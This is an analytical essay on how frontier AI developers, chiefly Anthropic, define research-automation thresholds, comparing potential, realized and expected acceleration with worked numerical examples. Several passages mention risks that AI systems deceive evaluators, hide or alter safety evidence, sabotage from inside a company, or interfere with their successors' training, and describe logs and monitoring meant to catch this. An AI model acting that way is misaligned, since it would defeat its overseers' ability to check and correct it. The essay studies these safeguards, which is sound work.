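# Potential versus realized acceleration as the trigger for research-automation safeguards

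## What a research-automation threshold is and what crossing it sets off

Companies that build advanced AI models now use them for AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of producing more capable AI systems. Several of these companies have published policies under which they will strengthen their safeguards if AI speeds this work up by a large amount. The point at which the stronger safeguards fall due is a research-automation threshold. It is not obvious what should mark that point. Suppose a developer has trained a model that would double the pace of AI progress if the staff gave it all the research work it can do, but hardly anyone in the company uses it for research, perhaps because it is new and expensive to run, or because the researchers do not yet trust its results. The pace of progress has not changed, so should the safeguards apply yet?

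Safeguards can be tied to potential acceleration, which is how much faster progress could be with the model than without AI, or to realized acceleration, which is how much faster it is given how the company actually uses the model. The argument for using potential acceleration is that the ability already exists, the company could start using it within weeks, and a thief who copied the model would have no reason to share the staff's hesitation about using it. But safeguards take time and money, and a test of what a model could do may overstate what it achieves in a working laboratory. A developer can also go by a forecast of what its next models will do, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in November 2026 when it declared its own threshold met.

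### Frameworks, thresholds and triggers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of AI capability or risk to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the policies covered AI R&D under various names: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, though each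 developer still chooses its own thresholds.

Within a framework, the threshold is the condition that calls for stronger safeguards, and the trigger is the evidence or event that counts as meeting it. A doubling of the pace of AI progress could be a threshold. Its trigger might be a high score on a set of research tasks, a staff survey, an upward bend in benchmark results or a forecast, and these would set off the safeguards at quite different times. Anthropic is fairly explicit about its AI R&D threshold, which is roughly either a set of models that could replace its whole research staff or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly owes much to automation. It is much less explicit about the trigger. In October 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance, saying that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible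 Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, it acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether it has passed a threshold.

Much of the public evidence on these questions appears in developers' own safety documents. A system card covers a single model and usually comes out with it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the combined risks of its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose markedly greater risks than earlier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), computed by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so scores for successive models show how fast capability is rising. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled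 person would need. It gives some idea of how large a research task a model could handle, but doesn't measure whether people actually give models such tasks.

### Why developers count AI R&D among the dangers

Faster research does no direct harm, but Anthropic's policy lists automated AI R&D beside biological weapons because Anthropic reasons that it could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. The worry is that models will improve faster than people can test them and build defences. Much of the checking happens at fixed intervals. If the pace of progress doubles, the six months between two Risk Reports cover what used to be a year of progress. Outside review adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and was published on 5 November, about sixteen weeks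 later. At twice the earlier pace, those sixteen weeks would cover what used to be more than seven months of progress.

Defence won't necessarily fall behind, because a developer can speed up its checks too. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing suite of automated evaluations, built because the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. But the company also keeps expert-led investigations, which are harder to speed up. The strength of the argument from speed therefore depends on how much of the checking people are willing and able to automate.

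The other main worry is that AI may come to do the work of checking AI. Anthropic expects that, at its threshold, AI systems might carry out much of the research behind its risk assessments while also being good at deception and at hiding or altering evidence. Analysts would then have to ask whether the key evidence for a model's safety had been manipulated. A model used inside an AI company might also have the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives a similar reason for Google DeepMind's attention to the subject: developers will probably integrate such models into the development and deployment of AI, where a model's undirected actions could do harm.

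The practice already exists on a small scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models act on goals their developers did not intend. Such a review seems harmless as one opinion among several, but it would be a problem if nobody were left who could check the assessment without Claude.

Anthropic's other reasons are more political. Its category formally covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, and Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now it tests only for AI R&D, which it considers closer to the models' current strengths and easier to assess. When it first added an AI R&D threshold in October 2024, it also thought this ability might give early warning of automated research in other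 fields.

Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, matters here because whoever copies them also gets the model's research ability. In May 2025, Anthropic held that the danger at the lower of its two AI R&D thresholds at the time came from sabotage by AI systems inside the company and generally did not depend on theft. For its current threshold, which is more demanding, it recommends protection against leading states. The change is reasonable, because a model that can replace a research department is worth much more to a rival government than one that can do a junior researcher's work.

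OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI counts AI self-improvement among the capabilities that meet these criteria. Measurability is the criterion most open to doubt, because testing what a model can do and measuring its effect on the pace of research can lead to different conclusions.

### What happens at the threshold

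Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research projects and a central log of all critical AI-development activity. AI would search that log for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including Anthropic's own AI systems. The company also plans to test Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically, and it wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

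The recommendations go further. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that using its models or stealing their weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. The developer's internal controls should hold even against its chief executive.

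Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed in some circumstances, such as when it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Elsewhere it says it would strongly consider a pause, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

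The clearest change at the crossing is that external review, a practice Anthropic is otherwise working toward, becomes an obligation. The obligation applies when a Risk Report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. At least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then receive a nearly complete version and publish an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. Anthropic asks for that opinion within 30 days. METR reviewed the August section on automated R&D before Anthropic had declared the threshold met, and so before the rule required a review.

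OpenAI ties its safeguards to two levels of capability. If a model reaches the High level in AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model and, as the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show, appropriate security controls while it develops it. If a model reaches the Critical level, the safeguards against severe harm must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The Critical rule suits research automation fairly well because a model speeds up research from inside the company, possibly long before any customer sees it, and safeguards required only at release would not cover that period.

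Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, detailed analyses meant to show that the developer has reduced a risk to a manageable level. It reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn and colleagues explain that in September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment for its advanced levels in machine-learning research. Most of the acceleration would come from large-scale internal use, so a review before that use has to be based on what the model could do, or on a forecast, because the effect can't yet have been observed. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a further set of levels, in certain domains, to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

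A developer can also limit internal use directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a restraint of that kind at the same time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contains no such waiting period, so this is an addition to the threshold's safeguards. The waiting period limits adoption, the share of the possible research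 work that people actually give to a model, without changing the model's ability.

### The position in November 2026

AI models now do a growing share of the laboratories' research work, mostly as assistants to people who remain in charge, but people disagree about whether they have yet doubled its pace. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic judged the model far from able to substitute for its researchers and engineers and found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. On 5 November, however, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the speed-up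 to AI. Anthropic presented a newer model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. One day later, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

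Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Others think Anthropic was late to say it had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded this from METR's published findings; she works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also disputed the card's finding. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic told investors in the same filing that it was still evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold.

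## Potential, realized and expected acceleration defined

Potential, realized and expected acceleration are all ratios of a pace of AI progress to a baseline rate. Realized acceleration uses the pace that results from how people actually use a model. Potential acceleration uses the pace the model would allow if people used it as fully as stated conditions permit. Expected acceleration is a forecast of realized acceleration over a stated coming period. A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 2 means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two.

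### Progress and its baseline

Doubling the pace is a larger change than it sounds, because gains in AI multiply. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer in a baseline year uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain altogether. Twice that rate of progress means two ninefold gains in one year, or roughly 81-fold. An index such as the ECI makes the comparison easier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying training compute by a given factor has tended to add about the same number of points each time, so twice the pace is roughly twice as many points a year.

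The baseline can be either the pace that today's staff and computing power would achieve without significant help from AI, or the pace in a fixed past period. The first isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe it because the laboratory no longer works that way. Anyone with the scores can calculate the second, but the ratio then also includes the effects of hiring and new data centres. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic writes that it cares about the model's own contribution, not the overall pace of a laboratory that happens to use it.

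Comparing against a past period can also make AI's contribution look too small. Research tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep up the current pace. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.8 of its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Realized acceleration is then 1.25 relative to the pace without AI, but only 1 relative to the old pace.

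A developer has to keep the same baseline, whichever one it chooses. If progress goes from 10 points a year to 20 and then to 30, a developer that always compares with the previous year measures accelerations of 2x and then 1.5x, although the pace has tripled since the first year.

### What "could accelerate" leaves open

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains a proposal for a threshold based only on realized acceleration. A model meets the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Applying the threshold requires a measure of progress, a baseline trend and a way to decide whether the model caused the acceleration. It doesn't require estimating how people might have used the model, because the result depends on how people actually used it, with the computers and tools they had.

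The claim that a model could double the pace of progress has no definite meaning until someone specifies who uses the model, how much computing power and what tools they have, and how much time they get to reorganise their work.

The user matters because a model adds less to a strong team than to a weak one, at least on tasks the strong team already does well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI depend on how expert the people are. A study of average programmers could therefore find a large gain that a leading laboratory would not get. Anthropic specifies the user in the first part of its threshold, which uses its own research staff as the comparison.

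Computing power determines how many copies of the model can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. A university with a few hundred chips could run the same model but would get the equivalent of far fewer researchers.

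The same condition can be written as a limit on cost. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Anthropic allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the human researchers. A model that could do all the staff's work at three times the cost would therefore meet Anthropic's condition but not Cunningham and colleagues'.

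The tools a model is given can greatly change its results. One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up on this task as equivalent to eight hours of a person's work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to forty hours, so changing the scaffold moved the model from just below the eight-hour mark to far above the forty-hour mark.

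Whether a model can replace a researcher can also depend on how much time is allowed for improving its scaffolding. In a small survey for the Mythos Preview card, one of 18 participants thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with participants.

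The period can't be too long either. Within a year or two, a model will have helped to build its successor, and much of the later acceleration will come from the successor. An estimate of one model's potential has to end before then. Potential acceleration is also separate from self-sustaining acceleration, a term Cunningham and colleagues use when AI systems are enough to keep capabilities accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A laboratory could work at a steady two times the baseline for years without reaching that point.

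A definite claim would therefore be, for example, that this developer's current staff could double the pace of progress within three months by running the model on half of the company's chips with the best tools now available. People could still disagree about whether this was true, but they would all be judging the same claim.

### An illustrative laboratory

The laboratory in this example is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. Its model can do a share *f* of the research work, counted in the time people would need for it, and does that work *s* times faster than they would. The staff give the model a share *a* of the work it can do, so *a* is adoption. The model then takes over a fraction *af* of all the work, and the time for that fraction shrinks to *af/s*. The rest takes as long as before. Compared with a laboratory without AI, the speed of the work is

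speed = 1 / ((1 − *af*) + *af/s*)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents.

Suppose the model can do 60% of the laboratory's work ten times as fast as the staff, so that *f* = 0.6 and *s* = 10. If the staff give it all of that work, its part takes 6% of the old total time instead of 60%, while the remaining 40% takes as long as before. The total falls to 46% of the old time, which makes the laboratory 2.17 times as fast. If the staff give the model only 30% of the work it can do, it takes over 18% of the total work, and the laboratory is 1.19 times as fast.

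Now suppose the developer tests the model and finds only *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 5, perhaps because the testers used poor tools. The developer would predict a speed of 1.67 at full use.

| Share of the possible work given to the model | Speed with the true ability (*f* = 0.6, *s* = 10) | Speed predicted from the test (*f* = 0.5, *s* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 95% | 2.05 | 1.61 |
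| 100% | 2.17 | 1.67 |

At 30% adoption, only the true potential acceleration exceeds a threshold of 2. Realized acceleration, at 1.19, and the potential the developer believes it has measured are both far below it, so someone who looked at either number would conclude that the threshold was still far off.

Realized acceleration would reach 2 only once the staff gave the model about 93% of the work it can do, because the work left to people soon takes up most of the time. For the same reason, the error in *f* is worse than the error in *s*. If a model can do only half the work, then however fast it is, the laboratory can never exceed twice its old speed, because people still take as long as before to do the other half. A test that misses some kinds of work altogether can therefore hide a crossing, however much the measured speed improves.

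### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another. If people and the model could always work side by side, full use would make the laboratory 2.5 times as fast instead of 2.17, because only the people's 40% would limit its speed. But people also have to explain tasks to the model and check its results, and the formula covers that time only if the estimate of *s* allows for it.

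It also assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same work, but researchers with cheap AI labour will run experiments they would not have bothered with before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions this alternative as Gustafson's law, where agents can take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed set sooner. The extra experiments might be valuable or nearly worthless, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

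The most serious simplification is the assumption that progress speeds up in proportion to research work. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the Mythos Preview card, it expects that doubling the rate would take far more than a doubling of headcount or hourly productivity, other things equal. Plausible reasons are that experiments need computing power that faster staff don't create, that the longest training runs take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, and that part of AI progress comes from training larger models.

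*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a rough conversion from staff speed to AI progress. The group assumes that research progress grows with staff speed to the power 0.55 and with computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. It also assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research progress runs about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

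If the invented laboratory's speed of 2.17 is the speed of its staff, this conversion gives a speed of only about 1.35 for AI progress. Even the true potential would then be below 2. The example shows how adoption and testing can make the three quantities differ, but whether a real laboratory with these numbers would cross a threshold depends on the conversion.

The conversion from staff speed to overall progress is very uncertain. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold speed-up yields anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1 times the progress. Anthropic put the productivity gain it had observed with Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about fortyfold. Redwood doubts this and thinks that a fortyfold speed-up would much more than double progress,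 if "productivity" means the speed of the staff. Even a developer that has measured its staff's speed-up quite precisely may therefore be unable to tell whether it has passed a threshold for progress.

A productivity figure also needs a clear definition. The Redwood Research post distinguishes four meanings: staff who work several times faster, a staff several times larger, the slowdown if people had to repeat last week's work without AI, and the share of the work that AI does. A commenter on the post called the last two relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does.

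The share of the work that a model does is particularly easy to mistake for a speedup. In the formula, a model that does 90% of the work ten times as fast makes the laboratory only about 5.3 times as fast, even if people spend no time on checking. Output can also overstate acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the code contributed per engineer per day rose to eight times its earlier level, but the company adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

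### An unused model and a better-equipped user

The definitions should also give sensible results in unusual cases. Suppose the invented laboratory finishes its model and locks it away before anyone has used it. Adoption is zero, so realized acceleration is 1, as it would be if the model were useless for research. If the company will certainly keep the model locked up, expected acceleration is also 1. Potential acceleration is still 2.17 under the example's assumptions, and it is the only one of the three that would be different if the model were useless.

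This works only if the stated conditions leave out the company's decision not to use the model. If "as fully as conditions permit" included the company's ban, potential acceleration would fall to 1 when the ban began and return to 2.17 when it ended. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that the possibility of automating research does not imply automation, since slow diffusion or regulation could keep people in their jobs. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period creates the same situation as the ban.

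The locked model is still less dangerous than one in daily use, because it doesn't speed up research while it stays locked. Its potential acceleration is how much it would speed up research if the lock failed.

In the second case, the developer uses the model for everything it can do but has few chips, so the model works at only twice the speed of people. With *f* = 0.6, the laboratory is 1.43 times as fast. A rival with plenty of chips could run the same model at ten times the speed of people, and its laboratory would be 2.17 times as fast. Adoption is complete in both places, so the difference comes from computing power. Potential acceleration crosses a threshold of 2 if the stated user is the rival, but not if it is the developer.

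Both answers are correct, so a threshold has to specify the user. A developer worried about the speed of its own research would reasonably use its own staff and chips, while one worried about theft would need to use the best-equipped organisation that might plausibly obtain the model. Anthropic's policy mixes the two by measuring its models against its own researchers but recommending security against leading states, some of which might have far more spare computing power.

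Each ratio is also measured against that actor's own baseline pace. If the rival has plenty of chips but a weak research staff, and its baseline pace is half the developer's, an acceleration of 2.17 brings it to only 1.09 times the developer's old pace, which is still slower than the developer at 1.43. Assessing whether a stolen model would change who is ahead therefore requires comparing actual speeds as well as the ratios.

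### What a forecast has to estimate

Expected acceleration runs into these difficulties too, because a forecaster needs an estimate of potential as well as a forecast of adoption. Realized acceleration can't rise above what the models allow. In the first version of the laboratory, growing adoption could raise the speed from 1.19 to 2.17, but going higher would require a better model. A forecaster who extends the recent trend past 2.17 is therefore assuming, perhaps implicitly, that a better model will arrive.

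An error in either the estimate of the model's ability or the adoption forecast is enough to make the expected acceleration wrong. If adoption will hold at 95% for the next six months, a forecaster who foresees this and knows the model's true ability expects an acceleration of 2.05. A forecaster who expects the same adoption but relies on the test expects 1.61 and misses the crossing. One who knows the true ability but expects adoption of only 60% expects 1.48 and also misses it.

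Forecasts also depend on what people believe AI will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI progress equal to that of 2018 to 2024 would take only two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. For scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%. They still thought strong acceleration unlikely, which makes sense if they doubted that success on projects would speed up the whole field.

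Potential acceleration may include that of models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 rested partly on its expectations for future models, which nobody could test at the time. The company had to judge how capable those models would be and how much of its research it would give them, and the latter is largely its own decision. A developer that plans not to use its next model for research can honestly forecast less acceleration, even though the model's potential is the same.

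## Anthropic's threshold: from an ability to an observed or expected doubling

Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling of the pace of progress as well as an observed one, so the company could base its November declaration partly on models that did not exist yet. Anthropic has rewritten the threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024, changing whether it depends on a model's ability, an acceleration that has happened or an acceleration that the company forecasts.

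### An ability defined by a growth rate

In October 2024 Anthropic defined the threshold as a model's ability either to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. Because this definition was about abilities, a model could apparently cross the threshold even if nobody used it.

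Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the full definition of dramatic acceleration in an appendix, and the changelogs record no change to it since October 2024. A model had the ability to cause dramatic acceleration if Anthropic "observed or projected" that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. An observed increase is realized acceleration and a projected one is expected acceleration, so the definition did not test the model's potential. Because the world's most capable model might have belonged to another company, a rival's training run could have satisfied the literal wording of a definition meant for Anthropic's own models.

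Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold in an average year. It multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly increase in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to a threshold of about 1,000-fold. The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure was 2, effective compute grew about 24-fold in an average year and the threshold should have been about 550-fold. If it was 4, the threshold should have been about 2,200-fold. The definition also didn't specify what had to cause the growth, so a year of unusually heavy spending on chips could have counted.

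In practice, Anthropic would probably have tested ability first. It treated the threshold as ruled out for any model that could not independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a person two to eight hours. It would test for the full threshold only once a model could do them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, even allowing for likely improvements in widely available techniques, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Doubt about potential acceleration was therefore enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, even if nobody had observed or forecast any acceleration.

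In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* split the two abilities into separate levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It required security against non-state thieves and a written case that Anthropic had identified and mitigated the main risks from models with misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration, and it required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the weights. AI R&D-4 depended only on a model's potential, since a model could reach it while Anthropic kept hiring entry-level researchers as before.

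### Two rewrites in early 2026

AI R&D-4 soon became hard to apply. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this level, but that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It was therefore doing much of what AI R&D-4 required without having settled whether any model had reached it. This seems a sensible way to handle an ability that is hard to test, because the safeguard can apply before people agree on whether a model has that ability.

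Two weeks later Anthropic dropped both levels. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold once Anthropic determined that the model "could compress" two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. This is the clearest case of potential acceleration in any version, since it required neither an observation nor a forecast. It also did not specify who would use the model, how much computing power they would have, or how long they would have to prepare. Sabotage risk got a separate threshold that depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher was no longer enough to meet any threshold.

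That wording lasted 37 days. Readers noticed that two years of progress in one could mean either twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of the researchers, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant the former. Claude Mythos Preview's fourfold productivity gain was far above a threshold of doubled productivity, but well short of the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic thought necessary to double progress, at least if "productivity" means the same thing in both figures.

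Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if the company's models could replace its whole research staff, or if the company observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress that was plausibly due to automation. Previously, Anthropic had to judge whether a model could double that pace. The policy also changed the baseline from the pace in 2018–2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research.

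On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The change looks substantive. If the locked-away model from the previous section could double the pace of progress, it would cross the threshold in version 3.0 but not the one in version 3.1, because it can't replace the whole staff and nobody observes or expects any acceleration. From April 2026, a model's potential to accelerate research counted only if the model could replace the whole staff or if the company expected to use that potential.

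Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left this threshold alone. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Pace used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Ability to automate an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration, observed or projected | Average of 2018–2024 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two conditions as separate levels | Average of 2018–2024 |
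| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | 2018–2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Ability to replace the whole research staff, or doubled progress, observed or expected | Pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same two conditions as in 3.1 | Pace expected without significant help from AI, and also the fastest extended pace seen without it |

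### The replacement clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold with two clauses, and meeting either is enough. One, which can be called the replacement clause, is met if Anthropic's models "would be able to" substitute fully for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This clause concerns potential acceleration, since it can be met without anyone losing their job or even using the models.

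The clause is very demanding about how much of the staff's work models can do. Models that could do 95% of it would not meet the clause, however fast they were. But the clause is oddly lenient about speed. Models that could do all of the work at the staff's present speed would meet it, although replacing the staff with them would not accelerate anything. Anthropic presumably assumes that a company with such models would run many copies of them.

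Whether a developer would double its pace of progress before its models could replace the whole staff depends on how much progress speeds up when research work does. Suppose the models do 95% of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest. The work would then go about 6.9 times as fast, according to the formula used for the invented laboratory. By Redwood Research's conversion, AI progress would be about 2.3 times as fast, so it would more than double while people still did 5% of the work. But if doubling progress takes a fortyfold gain, as Anthropic estimates, that 5% would prevent it, because it would keep the laboratory below twenty times its old speed. Progress could not double until the models did more than 97.5% of the work, and by then they would be close to replacing the staff.

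### The acceleration clause

The other clause applies when AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that probably stems from automated AI R&D. Anthropic breaks this down into several conditions.

The threshold requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it must look or how sure it must be. In ordinary English, a company expects a doubling if it thinks one is more likely than not within three years, or if it is almost certain of one next month. Anthropic therefore has a lot of freedom to decide when a forecast is strong enough. It also doesn't specify whether the progress is its own or the whole industry's, whereas version 2.2 referred to the world's most capable model.

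The policy gives an example of a doubling, from ninefold to roughly 81-fold growth a year, that uses smaller numbers than version 2.2 did. At the older estimate of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth would take only about one and a quarter years. The ninefold figure is an example, not Anthropic's estimate of the current pace, but the comparison shows that the size of a "doubling" depends heavily on the baseline.

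Since July the pace has had to be double two baselines at once: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. The pace required is therefore

required pace = 2 × the larger of (expected pace without AI, fastest extended pace seen without AI)

Suppose the fastest extended pace was 10 points a year on some index of capabilities. If progress without AI would now have slowed to 8 points a year, the required pace is still 20, double the historical rate. If new data centres would have raised the pace without AI to 12, the required pace is 24, double the expected rate. The historical rate keeps the requirement from falling when research gets harder, and the expected rate raises it when the company has more computing power.

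"Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good model can't set the baseline. Even so, the fastest stretch will usually be above the average, partly by chance, so the clause is harder to meet than one that uses the average, as version 2.2 did. Anthropic also has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If it puts that date too late, the baseline will include some of the acceleration due to AI, and later acceleration will look smaller.

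The standard of proof is lower for the cause of the doubling than for the doubling itself. It only has to be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. Lack of proof about what caused the acceleration is therefore not enough to block a finding.

Anthropic's last condition in April was that a continuation of the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic changed this to "seems likely to lead". Suppose AI takes over all the programming in a laboratory and doubles the pace of progress, but can't speed up the remaining work, so the pace stays at twice the old level. The April wording might have covered this laboratory, because somebody could find a way to automate the remaining work. The July wording probably doesn't, even though AI has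 doubled the pace.

Uncertainty about whether a model is over the threshold also no longer triggers Anthropic's safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Version 3.4 drops that default and says the threshold is met "if we determine" that one of the clauses applies. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, give final approval to the Risk Reports that discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Removing the default matters more for research automation than for most dangers, because Anthropic had already found it hard in February to rule out even the lower ability.

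Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. The old test, which used tasks of two to eight hours, was roughly such a threshold, but version 3.4 has no replacement for it.

### When AI only keeps progress from slowing

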